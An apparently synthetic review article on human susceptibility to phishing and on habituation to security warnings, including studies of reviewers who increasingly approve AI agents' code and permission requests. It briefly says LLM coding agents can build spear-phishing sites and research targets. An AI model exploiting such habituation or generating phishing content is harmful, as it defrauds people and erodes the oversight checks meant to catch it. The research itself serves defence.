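# Human susceptibility to automated social engineering: habituation, consent prompts and AI attackers

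## Social engineering, system prompts and human attention

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into an action that gives an attacker access, information or money. Wash's *You know how to identify phishing emails* recounts a 2017 case at MacEwan University in Canada. Someone posing as a construction contractor emailed an employee and asked the university to change the account number for its payments. A week later the real contractor rang to ask when the money would arrive. The university had already sent almost $12 million to criminals.

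Official definitions are often narrower. In the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), some definitions of *social engineering* cover only attempts to make someone reveal information, such as a password, while others also include unauthorized access and fraud. The MacEwan case fits only the wider definitions, because the employee changed a number but revealed no secret.

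Phishing is social engineering through a message made to look as if it comes from a trusted sender. For example, an email in a bank's colours might send customers to a copy of the bank's website to "confirm" their card details. Most of the definitions in NIST's *phishing* entry centre on this theft of personal information, by email or through a fake site. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient with facts about that person. A payroll clerk might get a message that names her manager and the accounting software her office adopted last month. Malloy and Bissyande (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, extend the term to messages aimed at a whole company or industry. They describe spear phishing as traditionally labour-intensive because somebody had to research each target.

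These messages arrive among many harmless ones. A prompt is any message from software that asks a person to respond, such as a cookie banner or a phone app's request to use the camera. (The word also refers to the text people give a language model, but "instruction" is clearer for that.) A notification is a routine message that carries no security risk, such as a calendar reminder. A security warning tells the user that an action may be dangerous. For example, a browser may fill the screen with a notice that the next site may steal passwords.

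Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* ranks security messages by how hard they are to ignore, from passive ones, such as an icon that changes colour, to active ones, which stop users from working until they respond. People notice active warnings, but Cranor argues that if one appears often and the hazard is slight, they may start to ignore it and also similar warnings about serious dangers.

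An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web search, email or a telephone line. An agent asked to arrange a dinner might search for restaurants, compare their opening hours and email one to book a table. The model uses these tools by writing text in a fixed format, which other software turns into commands.

### The five steps of an attack

An attack on a person usually has five steps: choosing a target, gathering facts, making contact, making a request and getting the target to comply. *Social Phishing* describes how Tom Jagatic and colleagues at Indiana University carried out all five in a harmless attack on their own students in 2005. They gathered facts first, using a program that crawled social network sites to learn who was friends with whom, then chose Indiana students aged 18 to 24 who had disclosed a good deal about themselves online.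 Each target received an email forged to look as if it came from a friend. It linked to a page that asked for the student's university password, at an address that plainly did not belong to the university. Of these students, 72% entered a valid password, compared with 16% of a control group who received the same message from an invented stranger with a university address.

Some attackers talk with a target for a while before making their real request. In *Towards Automating Social Engineering Using Social Networking Sites*, Huber, Kowalski and colleagues sketched a program that poses on Facebook as a prospective student. It begins with a small favour, asking whether the target's university teaches any master's programmes in English. It waits for a reply before asking the target to fill in a survey, which is the actual trap.

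Targets do not see an attacker selecting and researching them, so paying attention cannot help at that stage. They could only have protected themselves by publishing less. Many of the Indiana students did not understand how the researchers knew their friends' names and assumed that someone had read their address books.

Contact is the earliest point at which a careful person could stop the attack, by checking with the supposed sender through another channel, but few do so unless something in the message bothers them. Rick Wash asked 21 IT experts how they had caught phishing emails in their own inboxes, and reported in *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails* that they begin by trying to fit the message into their lives, much as anyone would. They notice small discrepancies until some feature, usually a link that asks for an action, reminds them that phishing is a possible explanation. They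 look for technical proof only after that. Ordinary users notice odd details too, Wash explained in Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021), but they also get plenty of strange emails that turn out to be real, and the hard part is remembering that an odd email could be phishing.

People have a last chance to notice the attack when they act, because the browser may show a warning or a wrong address. Either helps only if they notice it and then keep looking long enough to take it in, which Cranor treats as separate steps. She cites an eye-tracking study in which most users never looked for the lock icon that marked a secure connection. In the Indiana study, the fake site showed people who had just entered a password a message that the server was overloaded and they should try later. Some came back and entered the password again many times, though the wrong address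 was visible throughout.

Someone who notices an attack can still protect others after one person has fallen for it, if they raise the alarm quickly. In the Indiana attack, 70% of the successful logins came within the first 12 hours.

### How researchers measure susceptibility

The most common measure is the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a phishing message. It is easy to record but only loosely related to harm, since a person may click, distrust the page and leave. Many studies therefore count password entries as well. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long study inside a large company, treated clicked links and "dangerous actions" as separate outcomes. Reports to the security team add information that both counts miss, because neither count distinguishes a recipient who spots the fraud and alerts colleagues from one who never saw the message.

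The usual measure for security warnings is adherence, the share of warnings to which people respond with the safer option. To measure it, researchers have to show people a warning without telling them what the study is about. Cranor described one method on The CyberWire's podcast, *Research Saturday 11.2.19* (2019). Her team had people make a purchase and answer a survey about it, and meanwhile sent them a fake email from the vendor. Almost all of them clicked, which triggered the browser's phishing warning, and the researchers could then watch how they responded.

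Sorting tests cost less, but they measure only how well people recognize phishing once told to look for it, which leaves out the step that Wash found hardest. In *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025), for example, participants labelled 43 emails, of which 28 were phishing. The researchers also classed participants as susceptible if they missed more phishing emails than the median participant, a rule that would count nearly half of almost any group as susceptible, however skilled its members are. Asking people whether they have fallen for phishing in the past is also unreliable. No one who commented on the Indiana project's blog admitted to having fallen for the attack, and many spoke up on behalf of friends who had. The Indiana researchers concluded that surveys severely underestimate phishing success rates.

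Even a simple click rate depends on the denominator. If a company sends 1,000 test messages, its filters stop 100, 400 people open theirs and 100 click, the click rate is 10% of messages sent, 11% of messages delivered and 25% of messages opened. Diaz, Sherman and Joshi (2018), in *Phishing in an Academic Community*, sent phishing emails to 1,350 students and found that about 59% of those who opened the email clicked. The figure was about 70% among those who also answered a questionnaire afterwards. People who answer an unexpected questionnaire may well be more likely to respond to unexpected email.

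The right base for a click rate depends on its purpose. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) tested whether a visible security cue on a suspicious email would deter people from clicking. It counted only people who opened the email, because the others never saw the cue. Of those who opened it, 48.9% clicked without the cue and 37.2% with it, a weaker effect than the same cue had when participants were role-playing. The rate among openers would be far too high for estimating how many accounts a campaign would capture.

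The choice of participants can change a figure just as much. The Indiana researchers sampled "typical phishing victims rather than typical students", so 72% is not an estimate for students in general. *Honeybot, Your Man in the Middle for Automated Social Engineering*, by Lauinger, Pankakoski and colleagues, reports click rates from 0% to 76.1% on internet chat channels. When links were posted publicly, 1.7% of users on two dating channels clicked and nobody on a general channel did, counting everyone online as having seen the links. The 76.1% rate is for people who had already answered a stranger's greeting and were chatting with a human partner, whose links the program secretly replaced.

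Ethics rules limit what anyone can measure here. As Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, put the problem, an ethical experiment must expose participants to no risk, while an accurate one must resemble a real attack. Asking for consent beforehand makes people more cautious than usual. Review boards can waive it, but Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* allows this only where the risk is minimal, and in general rules out deception if people might have declined had they known the true purpose. Practice has varied a good deal:

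- The Indiana team had its board's approval and checked passwords without storing them. It still drew 30 complaints from 1,731 participants, and some critics wanted the researchers fired or prosecuted.
- Huber and colleagues asked three Swedish universities for permission to stage a realistic attack. None had a comparable ethics board, no approval came, and the team ran two tamer experiments.
- Lauinger and colleagues consulted their university's lawyers and went ahead without consent or any later explanation, partly because they feared upsetting people about an attack that had not really happened.

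No ethics board would let researchers empty a participant's bank account, so experiments tend to end at a harmless click or a discarded password. As a result, controlled studies provide the least evidence about the most harmful actions.

### Automation before language models

The word "phishing" first appeared in AOHell, a hacking tool written by Koceilah Rekouche, a teenager on the online service AOL. In January 1995 he added a function that automated phishing by sending the same message, supposedly from AOL staff, to everyone in a chat room. Rekouche recalls in *Early Phishing* (2011) that AOL usually closed the offending account within five minutes, but by then the tool could have reached 200 to 300 people. Bulk email later used the same approach to send one text to millions of recipients. Bots on social networks then automated choosing targets and gathering facts. In 2009 Huber's program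 could find a given company's employees on Facebook, but after three messages, test subjects put the chance that they were talking to a machine at 80%. A year later Lauinger's team avoided this problem by having a bot relay messages between two real people, each of whom took the bot for the other. Friend requests needed hardly any conversation. In 2011 Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 fake Facebook accounts for eight weeks for *The Socialbot Network*, sending 8,570 requests and reaching success rates of up to 80%. Facebook blocked a fifth of the accounts, and only because users had flagged them.

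The remaining obstacle was writing the messages. One early program that composed its own phishing emails got 2 replies to 41 messages. In 2016, Seymour and Tully's *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* described a tool that wrote phishing posts for Twitter, where readers forgive clumsy English. It picked out promising users, seeded a small neural network with words each person often used, and posted the resulting tweet, with a link, in the hour when that person was usually active. The reported click rate on 90 posts was "between 30% and 66%". *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (Seymour and Tully, 2018) explains that every link received visits, but some came from automatic scanners. The lower figure counts only visits through Twitter's own link service, and the higher one adds visits from countries where such scanners seemed unlikely. In a two-hour contest,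 without the timing feature, the tool reached 819 people and got at most 275 clicks, while a human competitor reached 129 and got 49. The human did slightly better per target, 38% against at most 34%, so the machine's advantage was volume. Language models have since removed the clumsy English, and agents can also look up the facts and build the fake website. Malloy and Bissyande think the main novelty is how little skill an attacker now needs.

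### Why people click without reading

Many people who click have read the message. Zinaida Benenson and two colleagues sent over 1,200 students a link to party pictures from a non-existent person, and 20% of email recipients and 42.5% of Facebook recipients clicked. When asked why, 34% named curiosity and 27% said the message fitted what they were expecting, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *Spear Phishing Attacks* (2017). Careless clicks, in which the person responds without considering the content at all, are different and have three main explanations.

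Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something because they have seen it repeatedly. Rankin and colleagues' standard definition, quoted in *Habituation to pain*, excludes declines caused by tired senses or muscles. *Learning in Plants* lists the usual signs. The response fades faster when the stimulus is weak and frequent, the fading carries over to similar stimuli, and the response returns after a long break or a strong new stimulus.

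Fatigue is a general drop in effort after many decisions, whatever kind of decision comes next. An office worker who has spent the afternoon approving expense claims may approve a login request without checking it, even if she has never seen that kind of request before.

The person may also have judged, reasonably, that reading the prompts is not worth the time. Someone who sees 50 prompts a day and takes ten seconds to read each would need about 50 hours a year to read them all. If one of those prompts is dangerous, skipping them is a sensible policy when the damage takes an afternoon to repair, but a terrible one when the damage is the loss of a pension.

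The click looks the same in each case, so researchers have to change something and watch what happens to attention.

| Change | If habituation is the cause | If fatigue is the cause | If reading seems not worth the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt looks new but the risk is the same | Attention returns | Little change | Little change |
| Many unrelated decisions come before an unfamiliar prompt | Little change | Attention drops | Little change |
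| A wrong answer becomes much more costly | Little change | Partial recovery at most | People start to read |

Real results will be less clear-cut. A new design may lead a sensible person to suspect a new risk and read the prompt for that reason, which has nothing to do with habituation. A night's rest does little to distinguish habituation from fatigue, since both can fade with time. More than one explanation can also apply to the same person, who may reasonably decide to skip a type of prompt and, hundreds of prompts later, no longer notice it.

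## How people stop noticing a warning they have seen before

Suppose a browser warns someone that a site may be unsafe, the site turns out to be fine, and the same warning appears on each of the next two days. In the early 1960s, the Russian physiologist Evgeni Sokolov developed the best-known account of how the brain handles such repetition. The first time the person sees the warning, the brain stores a model of it, including its colours and layout. When a warning next appears, the brain compares it with the model, automatically and without the person's knowledge. If the two match, the brain suppresses its usual reaction to something new, which is to turn towards it and take it in. If they differ, the reaction returns. Turatto, in *Habituation (of attentional capture) is not what you think it is*, describes this as prediction, in which a stimulus attracts attention to the extent that it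 differs from what the brain has learned to expect.

Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that repetition sets off two independent processes, one that weakens the response and another, sensitization, that strengthens it. Behaviour depends on how the two combine, which helps explain why a response sometimes grows before it fades. Research on security warnings sometimes also credits Groves and Thompson with the matching model, but Hall and Rodríguez, in *Habituation and Conditioning*, attribute it to Sokolov. They add that the 1970 theory's account of habituation "does little more than restate the basic observation" that a repeated stimulus loses its effect.

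The main evidence for such a comparison is that small changes bring the response back. Turatto's group found that people's eyes jump towards a sudden flash less and less as it recurs, and that the jumps return when the flash changes colour. In another experiment, people learned to ignore a flash that came at a predictable moment, but it caught their attention again when it came one second later. Tired eyes would not recover just because the colour or timing changed. *The mechanism of dishabituation* adds a second test, which is that the response to the old stimulus should also revive after the changed one. Habituation carries over to similar stimuli, so routine notifications may also weaken people's response to a security warning.

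The response also recovers with rest, though seldom fully. In their 2009 list of the characteristics of habituation, Rankin and colleagues wrote that a response recovers "at least partially" once the stimulus stops. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) quotes the list at length. After several rounds of repetition and rest, the response fades faster or further each time. Researchers have agreed on most of these facts for decades but still have three competing theories to explain them.

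One of these theories, Allan Wagner's, offers a reason why recovery is only partial. It treats the brain's representation of a stimulus as a large set of elements, each of them inactive, active or temporarily unable to respond. In simulations by Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues, a brief stimulus activates 80% of the inactive elements. At every later moment, 10% of the active elements become unresponsive, but only 2% of the unresponsive ones become available again. A second stimulus 32 moments later has about half the peak effect of the first, because many elements still cannot respond. This reduction wears off with time. But the brain also learns to associate the stimulus with its surroundings, so that the surroundings alone make the stimulus expected, and a night's rest does not undo this learning.

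If habituation depends on context in the way Wagner's theory requires, someone who ignores a warning on an office computer might notice it on a different machine. The evidence is mixed. An earlier review by Hall concluded that habituation did not depend on context in this way, but *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) found that in some cases it does.

Habituation is also different from habit. An appendix to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* places habituation at the stage of attention and habit at the stage of action. Someone with a habit of clicking "OK" may have seen the warning clearly, while a habituated person may not notice that today's warning differs from yesterday's.

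### Five days in a brain scanner

Early experiments on warnings packed many repetitions into one laboratory session. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* and saw activity in visual areas drop sharply at the second exposure. They also found that people habituated less to "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time. A single session cannot show whether people recover overnight, or whether they get used to the changes too. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, reports two longer experiments that tested these questions.

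The first used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, together with an eye tracker. The team recruited 16 people aged 19 to 29 and lost one to a scanner fault, so the results rest on 15. Each of them lay in the scanner at the same time of day for five days running and looked at 260 images a day, for three seconds each. Only 160 of the 260 were security warnings, although the paper at one point describes all of them that way:

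- 20 warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same.
- Another 20 also appeared four times a day, but in four versions: with a symbol, on a red background, with a jiggle and with a zoom effect.
- 20 ordinary software screens appeared four times a day.
- 20 further software screens were new each day.

Fatigue would have weakened the response to the new screens as well, so they helped to separate habituation from fatigue. Participants had to rate how serious each image's content was and did so 99.8% of the time, so they had not given up on the task.

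Activity in the visual areas fell as the warnings recurred, and people looked around the images less. The average number of fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes something in, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, fixations fell by about 0.31 with each repetition of a fixed warning and about 0.20 with each repetition of a changing one. Over the whole week, they fell by 0.115 and 0.091 per viewing, respectively. Changing the design therefore slowed the decline by about a third within a day but only about a fifth over the week, a smaller benefit than the paper's word "substantially" suggests.

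Three repetitions of a warning within a day reduced eye fixations by about 0.76 per warning. After a night without warnings, people regained an average of 0.37, roughly half the loss. Brain scans showed recovery in nearly every relevant area on the second, third and fourth days, but no statistically significant recovery on the fifth.

*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) had already reported the same pattern in a five-day scanner study. It appears to be the same experiment, so the two reports should count as one piece of evidence. The setting was also very artificial, since participants saw 160 warnings in a quarter of an hour while lying in a noisy scanner, and nothing depended on their answers. People who look less at a warning do not necessarily make worse decisions, because they may recognize it at a glance and correctly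 refuse.

### Three weeks in an app store

The second experiment measured those decisions. Vance and colleagues built a working app store for Android phones and told students that an unrelated party ran it. Every weekday for three weeks, students chose from ten little-known apps in a new category, installed three on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm. Four were forbidden: charging the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time and selling browsing data.

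Before they started, the students had to pass a quiz on the forbidden permissions, so they knew exactly what to refuse. The instructions also warned that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. At least one of the first three apps a student picked each day came with a forbidden permission, and every further app had a 50% chance of one. A student who refused an app had to go back and choose another, which took a little extra effort.

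Of 134 students, 32 dropped out in the first seven days. The remaining 102 saw 7,248 warnings, an average of 71 each, or 4.74 per weekday. About 37% of the warnings contained a forbidden permission, and the adherence figures cover only those. The warning always looked the same for 55 students, while the other 47 saw 16 designs, half of them animated, in sets of four that changed every four days.

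Both groups began at 87% adherence. After three weeks, the fixed-warning group had fallen to 55% and the changing-warning group to 76%. All the students in the changing-warning group later said they had noticed the changes, so the designs kept some of their effect even on people who knew about them. The unequal group sizes leave a small doubt, because if more people dropped out of the changing-warning group, those who stayed may have been more diligent to begin with.

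Vance and colleagues' predictions about recovery were less well supported than their predictions about decline. They expected changing warnings to produce a larger overnight recovery, because they thought the brain would form a less stable model of them and forget it sooner. None of the scans, eye tracking or app store data supported this. They also expected recovery to shrink from day to day, but only the eye tracking showed this. No measure supported their last prediction, that recovery would shrink more slowly for changing warnings. Changing a warning's design thus seems to slow habituation while it is happening, but not to increase overnight recovery.

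### Working through the fitted model

The team summarized the app-store results with a logistic model, which predicts the odds that a student refuses a forbidden permission. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 80% adherence means odds of 4. The model works with the logarithm of the odds because each extra warning then subtracts a fixed amount. Leaving out overnight recovery and the differences between individuals, the log-odds after *n* warnings are:

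- Fixed warning: 2.082 − 0.027*n*
- Changing warning: 2.320 − 0.012*n*

The second line adds 0.238 to the first line's starting value and 0.015 to its slope. For the average student at the end of the experiment, *n* is 71. With a fixed warning, the log-odds are 2.082 − 1.917 = 0.165. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives odds of 1.18, so the predicted adherence is 1.18 divided by 2.18, or 54%. With a changing warning, the log-odds are 2.320 − 0.852 = 1.468, the odds are 4.34 and the predicted adherence is 81%.

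| Warnings seen so far | Predicted adherence, fixed warning | Predicted adherence, changing warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 91% |
| 35 | 76% | 87% |
| 71 | 54% | 81% |

The observed rates at the end were 55% for the fixed warning and 76% for the changing one. The simplified model predicts the first almost exactly but is five points too high for the second. Most of that gap comes from the 0.238 term, which gives the changing warning a higher starting rate, although the two groups began level. The term is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and without it the prediction is 77%. The model also describes a typical student, and the average across students who differ a good deal will usually be closer to 50%.

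The close match for the fixed warning is partly luck. In the full model, a day or more of rest before a risky warning multiplies the odds of adherence by about 2.2. For a student who has seen 71 fixed warnings, that would raise predicted adherence from 54% to about 70%. Many of the risky warnings were the first of the day, so the full model should predict rather more than 54% overall. The evidence for the recovery effect is weak, however. The effect is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of nearly 6%.

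The observed percentages are also uncertain. If the risky warnings were spread evenly over the 15 days, each group made 80 to 100 relevant decisions on the last day, which gives a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way. Differences between people also mattered more than the factors the researchers varied. The number of warnings, the design and the rest periods together explain about 10% of the variation in decisions, and adding individual differences raises this to 35%.

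The formula does not reliably predict adherence much beyond 71 warnings. Its predicted adherence for the fixed design keeps falling, to below 4% at 200 warnings, whereas habituation normally levels off.

### Did people stop noticing, or stop worrying?

No student was harmed by accepting a forbidden permission. The apps were safe, no one's photos disappeared, and students saw no sign that the threat about course credit was carried out. A sensible student could have read every warning carefully and concluded by the second week that the store was harmless. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call the "crying wolf" effect.

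Both groups had the same uneventful experience, but adherence fell by 32 points in the group that saw a fixed warning and by 11 points in the group whose warning changed. About two thirds of the fixed-warning group's decline therefore depended on how the warning looked. The other 11 points could come from habituation to the changing designs, from learning that the risk was small, or from boredom with the task.

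Even the two thirds may not be entirely due to novelty. Some of the changing designs flashed, spun or pulsed, and people habituate more slowly to strong stimuli than to weak ones. Neither experiment included a group that saw one striking design every time, so the results don't separate the effect of changing the warning from the effect of making it more conspicuous. A new look might also have made some students suspect a new risk.

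Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, reran an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people dismissed a series of dialogs until the text changed and told them to choose "No" instead. In the rerun, 28% obeyed at once after one earlier dialog, and 15% did after twenty. The original figures were 47% and 21%, so immediate compliance fell with repetition in both experiments but was lower in the rerun.

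In a later version of the experiment, participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents each time they accepted a message signed by the University of Bonn, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted one signed by "Unknown". A comparison group had no bonus. Everyone in fact had access to the full payment afterwards. Across 1,236 participants, the risk of loss reduced wrong acceptances by 12 to 14 percentage points. Seeing twenty earlier dialogs instead of one increased wrong acceptances by 16 points, but requiring people to swipe across the message before accepting cancelled nearly all of that increase.

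Consequences clearly matter, and an experiment without them will exaggerate how careless people are. Participants who lost a larger bonus the first time did better afterwards, though the correlation was weak (0.13). But repetition still had an effect when money was at stake, and the best-fitting statistical model had no term for the bonus weakening that effect. The 16 points reflect more than repetition, because Busse and colleagues also made risky messages rarer for people who saw more dialogs, which made accepting without reading safer for them. Answering dialogs was also the participants' main task, whereas a warning normally interrupts something else.

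Habituation may not be clearly separable from learning that nothing bad happens. Hall and Rodríguez reviewed experiments in which a second event followed the repeated stimulus, and found that this often slowed or prevented habituation. Rats soon stop turning towards a light that appears on its own, but they keep turning towards it if food follows at random half the time. In people, a skin response to a light faded when a tone always followed it and persisted much longer when the tone followed only half the time. By this reasoning, people might keep noticing a warning that is sometimes followed by trouble, and the usual run of false alarms is close to the best way to make them stop.

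*Habituation as optimal filtering* starts from the related idea that habituation helps an organism judge whether a repeated stimulus is a threat. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond creature, contracts when knocked and cannot feed while contracted. After enough harmless knocks, it stops reacting and resumes feeding. An office worker who stops reading false alarms saves time in much the same way, but an attacker can imitate those alarms.

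People can also relax without seeing any warnings. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026) is an interview study of North Korean defectors in China, who face surveillance they can seldom see. It found that some became less careful simply because a long time had passed and nothing had happened. Others relaxed after learning more about the actual dangers, and their precautions became more precise. The first group had no repeated prompt to get used to, so their loss of caution fits learning from the absence of harm better than it fits Sokolov's matching model. Because surveillance may have consequences long after the act that exposed someone, a long period without harm was poor evidence that they were safe.

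### Evidence from 2026

Nobody appears to have rerun the app-store experiment, so its three-week result still rests on 102 students at one university. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) gives a study by Busse and colleagues as its example of a replication on habituation to security warnings, but that study lasted about six minutes per person.

The closest recent evidence over a longer period comes from people who review code written by AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers on the code-sharing site GitHub through 11,429 reviews over seven months. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become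 more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation for the rise in approvals. They argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely, and they take the drop in comments as a sign of less inspection. The argument is weak, because reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on. All four of the main agents were updated during the period, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the code improved. Every piece of code is also different, unlike a warning that keeps the same layout. The study shows that approval rises with experience over months of real work, but it cannot show that people stopped looking.

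In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners similarly reported becoming less careful over time when AI agents asked for permission to act. They clicked through familiar prompts, sometimes because they were short of time. The study concludes that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, and not necessarily because they trust the agent more. Self-reports cannot separate these causes, and they are especially poor at detecting habituation because people do not notice it happening.

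## How routine notifications weaken warnings people have never seen

People can react weakly to a security warning they have never seen if it looks like something they have already learned to ignore. This is called generalization of habituation. An accountant who has closed hundreds of "Export complete" boxes may close a box about a stolen password just as quickly if it has the same grey frame and the same button in the same corner.

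Software companies make their dialogs look alike so that people who have learned one program can easily use the next. Apple and Microsoft give developers guidelines and ready-made components to keep programs consistent. Vance, Eargle and colleagues, in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), argue that this consistency can weaken warnings, because people who see many harmless dialogs may already be deeply habituated to a rare warning that shares their design. They add that visual learning may also contribute. With practice, the visual system processes familiar patterns more efficiently. This learning also carries over to similar patterns and can last much longer than habituation.

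In 2008 Egelman, Cranor and Hong saw some laboratory participants disregard a phishing warning because they mistook it for one they had seen before. Amer and Maris found that people who had habituated to an error message in one setting also ignored an identical-looking one in another. But both of these earlier studies involved two messages of the same type, so it remained unclear whether harmless notifications could weaken the response to a security warning.

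### One warning per person

To find out, Vance and colleagues recruited 600 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Participants had ten seconds to decide whether a picture on a web page showed Batman as a cartoon or in a photograph. They believed each mistake cost them five cents of a 50-cent bonus, although the researchers paid everyone in full. They also believed the pages were live outside sites that they visited at their own risk, but they were screenshots. After each picture, a small box modelled on the Firefox browser's location request showed their score, and they had to click "continue" to go on.

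At some point a security message replaced the score box, and the task ended once the participant responded. Half the participants saw this message after their first picture, before any score box. The other half saw it after their fifteenth, when they had already clicked through 14 score boxes. The researchers used four imitation Firefox messages and showed each one to about 60 people at each point. Two of them, a request for the user's location and a request to install a browser extension, looked much like the score box. The other two looked quite different. They were a prompt to save a program file and a prompt to open a spreadsheet containing macros, which are small embedded programs that can carry malware.

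| Firefox message | Resemblance to the score box | Accepted when shown first | Accepted after 14 score boxes | Odds multiplied by (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location request | Closest | 25% | 46% | 2.60 (1.20 to 5.62) |
| Extension request | Close | 25% | 39% | 1.95 (0.89 to 4.24) |
| Spreadsheet with macros | Slight | 13% | 8% | 0.59 (0.18 to 1.92) |
| Saving a program file | Slight | 3% | 3% | 1.00 (0.14 to 7.34) |

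The percentages are calculated from the odds in the paper. When the location request came first, one person accepted it for every three who refused, so the odds of accepting were 0.33. After 14 score boxes, the odds were 2.6 times as high, or 0.86, so 46% accepted. The share who refused therefore fell from 75% to 54% within a few minutes, although nobody had seen the request before in the task.

The result for the extension request is borderline. Vance and colleagues used one-sided tests, with p-values of 0.008 for the location request and 0.047 for the extension request. Two-sided tests would double these to about 0.016 and 0.094, and the extension result would no longer pass the usual 5% threshold.

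Agreement to the two dissimilar messages did not rise significantly, but this is weak evidence that a different look protects people. Only about two people in each group of 60 agreed to save the program file, so the uncertainty interval for that message includes the 2.6-fold increase found for the location request. The messages also differed in content, and an offer to save a program is suspicious during a picture-sorting task whatever it looks like. Showing the same request in two designs would have better isolated the effect of appearance.

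### Speed, attention and the duck

The researchers also timed people's responses and tracked their mouse movements, reasoning that people move the cursor more slowly while reading. According to the fitted model, people answered the location request about 1.1 seconds sooner after 14 score boxes than at the start, and the extension request about 0.7 seconds sooner. Response times for the spreadsheet message barely changed. People answered the program-file message about half a second sooner. The paper's text describes this as no change, although its table gives a p-value of 0.021.

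The mouse data fit the theory less well. Cursor speed across the four messages was about 37% higher after the score boxes, which suggests people paid less attention in general. But the paper's coefficients imply the increase was about three times as large for the program-file message as for the location request. If resemblance to the score box determined how much attention people lost, the increase should have been larger for the location request.

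Another 120 participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message, half of them at the start and half after 14 score boxes. If the task had simply tired people out, the second group should have responded to the duck differently from the first. The second group closed it no faster and moved their cursors slightly more slowly, but neither difference was statistically significant. Vance and colleagues conclude that fatigue did not cause the weaker response to the warnings.

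The duck makes general tiredness an unlikely explanation, as does the fact that the task took only about five minutes. The duck is weaker evidence against carelessness about risk, because closing a picture of a duck requires no judgement about safety. People who had visited 14 apparently live sites without trouble might also have reasonably concluded that the sites were safe, but that should have made them more willing to accept the spreadsheet too, and acceptance of the spreadsheet fell slightly. Vance and colleagues also mention that people may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

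Among people who saw their message after 14 score boxes, those shown the extension request were about 16 times as likely as those shown either dissimilar message to say in a survey afterwards that they had not noticed it. People who saw their message first showed no such difference. Participants generally found the fake messages realistic.

Participants in the experiment saw 14 notifications in a few minutes, far more than most people see in that time. The experiment therefore shows that a short burst can affect how people respond to the next similar message, but not whether the same number spread over a day or a week would have that effect.

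### A different look or a different action

Changing a warning's colours may not be enough if people also click out of habit. In *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues suggest that a warning could break the habit by requiring a different action. For example, if people have to drag a slider, the usual click does nothing and they must work out what to do.

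Kirwan and colleagues proposed a brain-scan experiment to test both kinds of change. People would sort images in the scanner while routine notifications and occasional warnings appeared. Some warnings would be standard, some would look distinctive and some would require a different action. New software images would serve the same purpose as the duck. The team planned to examine visual areas that recognize objects, the medial temporal lobe, which helps people tell similar things apart, and areas that control movement. Comparing these areas could show whether habituation carries over because the warning looks familiar, because the response is familiar, or both.

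*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), by the same team and with the same main title as its 2019 study, reports two field experiments and one fMRI experiment. They showed that habituation to notifications carries over to security warnings, and that giving warnings either a different appearance or a different mode of response reduces the effect. The field experiments extend the earlier finding beyond a rushed online task. The team also argues that generalization happens unconsciously, so it may affect even people who can tell a warning from a notification when they think about it. If that is right, teaching people to recognize warnings will not solve the problem.

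The finding about modes of response fits the earlier experiment by Busse and colleagues, in which making people swipe across a message cancelled nearly all the effect of having seen twenty dialogs. Swiping also draws the eye across the text and takes longer than clicking, so some of the benefit may come from the delay. Kirwan and colleagues suggest that a different action might also help by making the unsafe choice more work. Chrome, for example, makes users click "Advanced" on some warnings before it offers a way past them.

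Both remedies depend on keeping the special design rare. If every shopping app used a red frame and a slider to announce a sale, people would soon get used to those too. Designers who want warnings to stand out therefore have a reason to keep routine notifications consistent, as long as warnings have a different design.

### Warnings that arrive in the middle of something

Even a distinctive warning can fail if it arrives while people are busy with something else. People perform worse when they try to do two things at once, even when both are easy, an effect called dual-task interference. The tasks may share a limited mental capacity, or they may both need a mental process that can serve only one at a time. Earlier research mostly measured how an interruption harms the task people were already doing. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) measured how well people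 handle the interruption itself.

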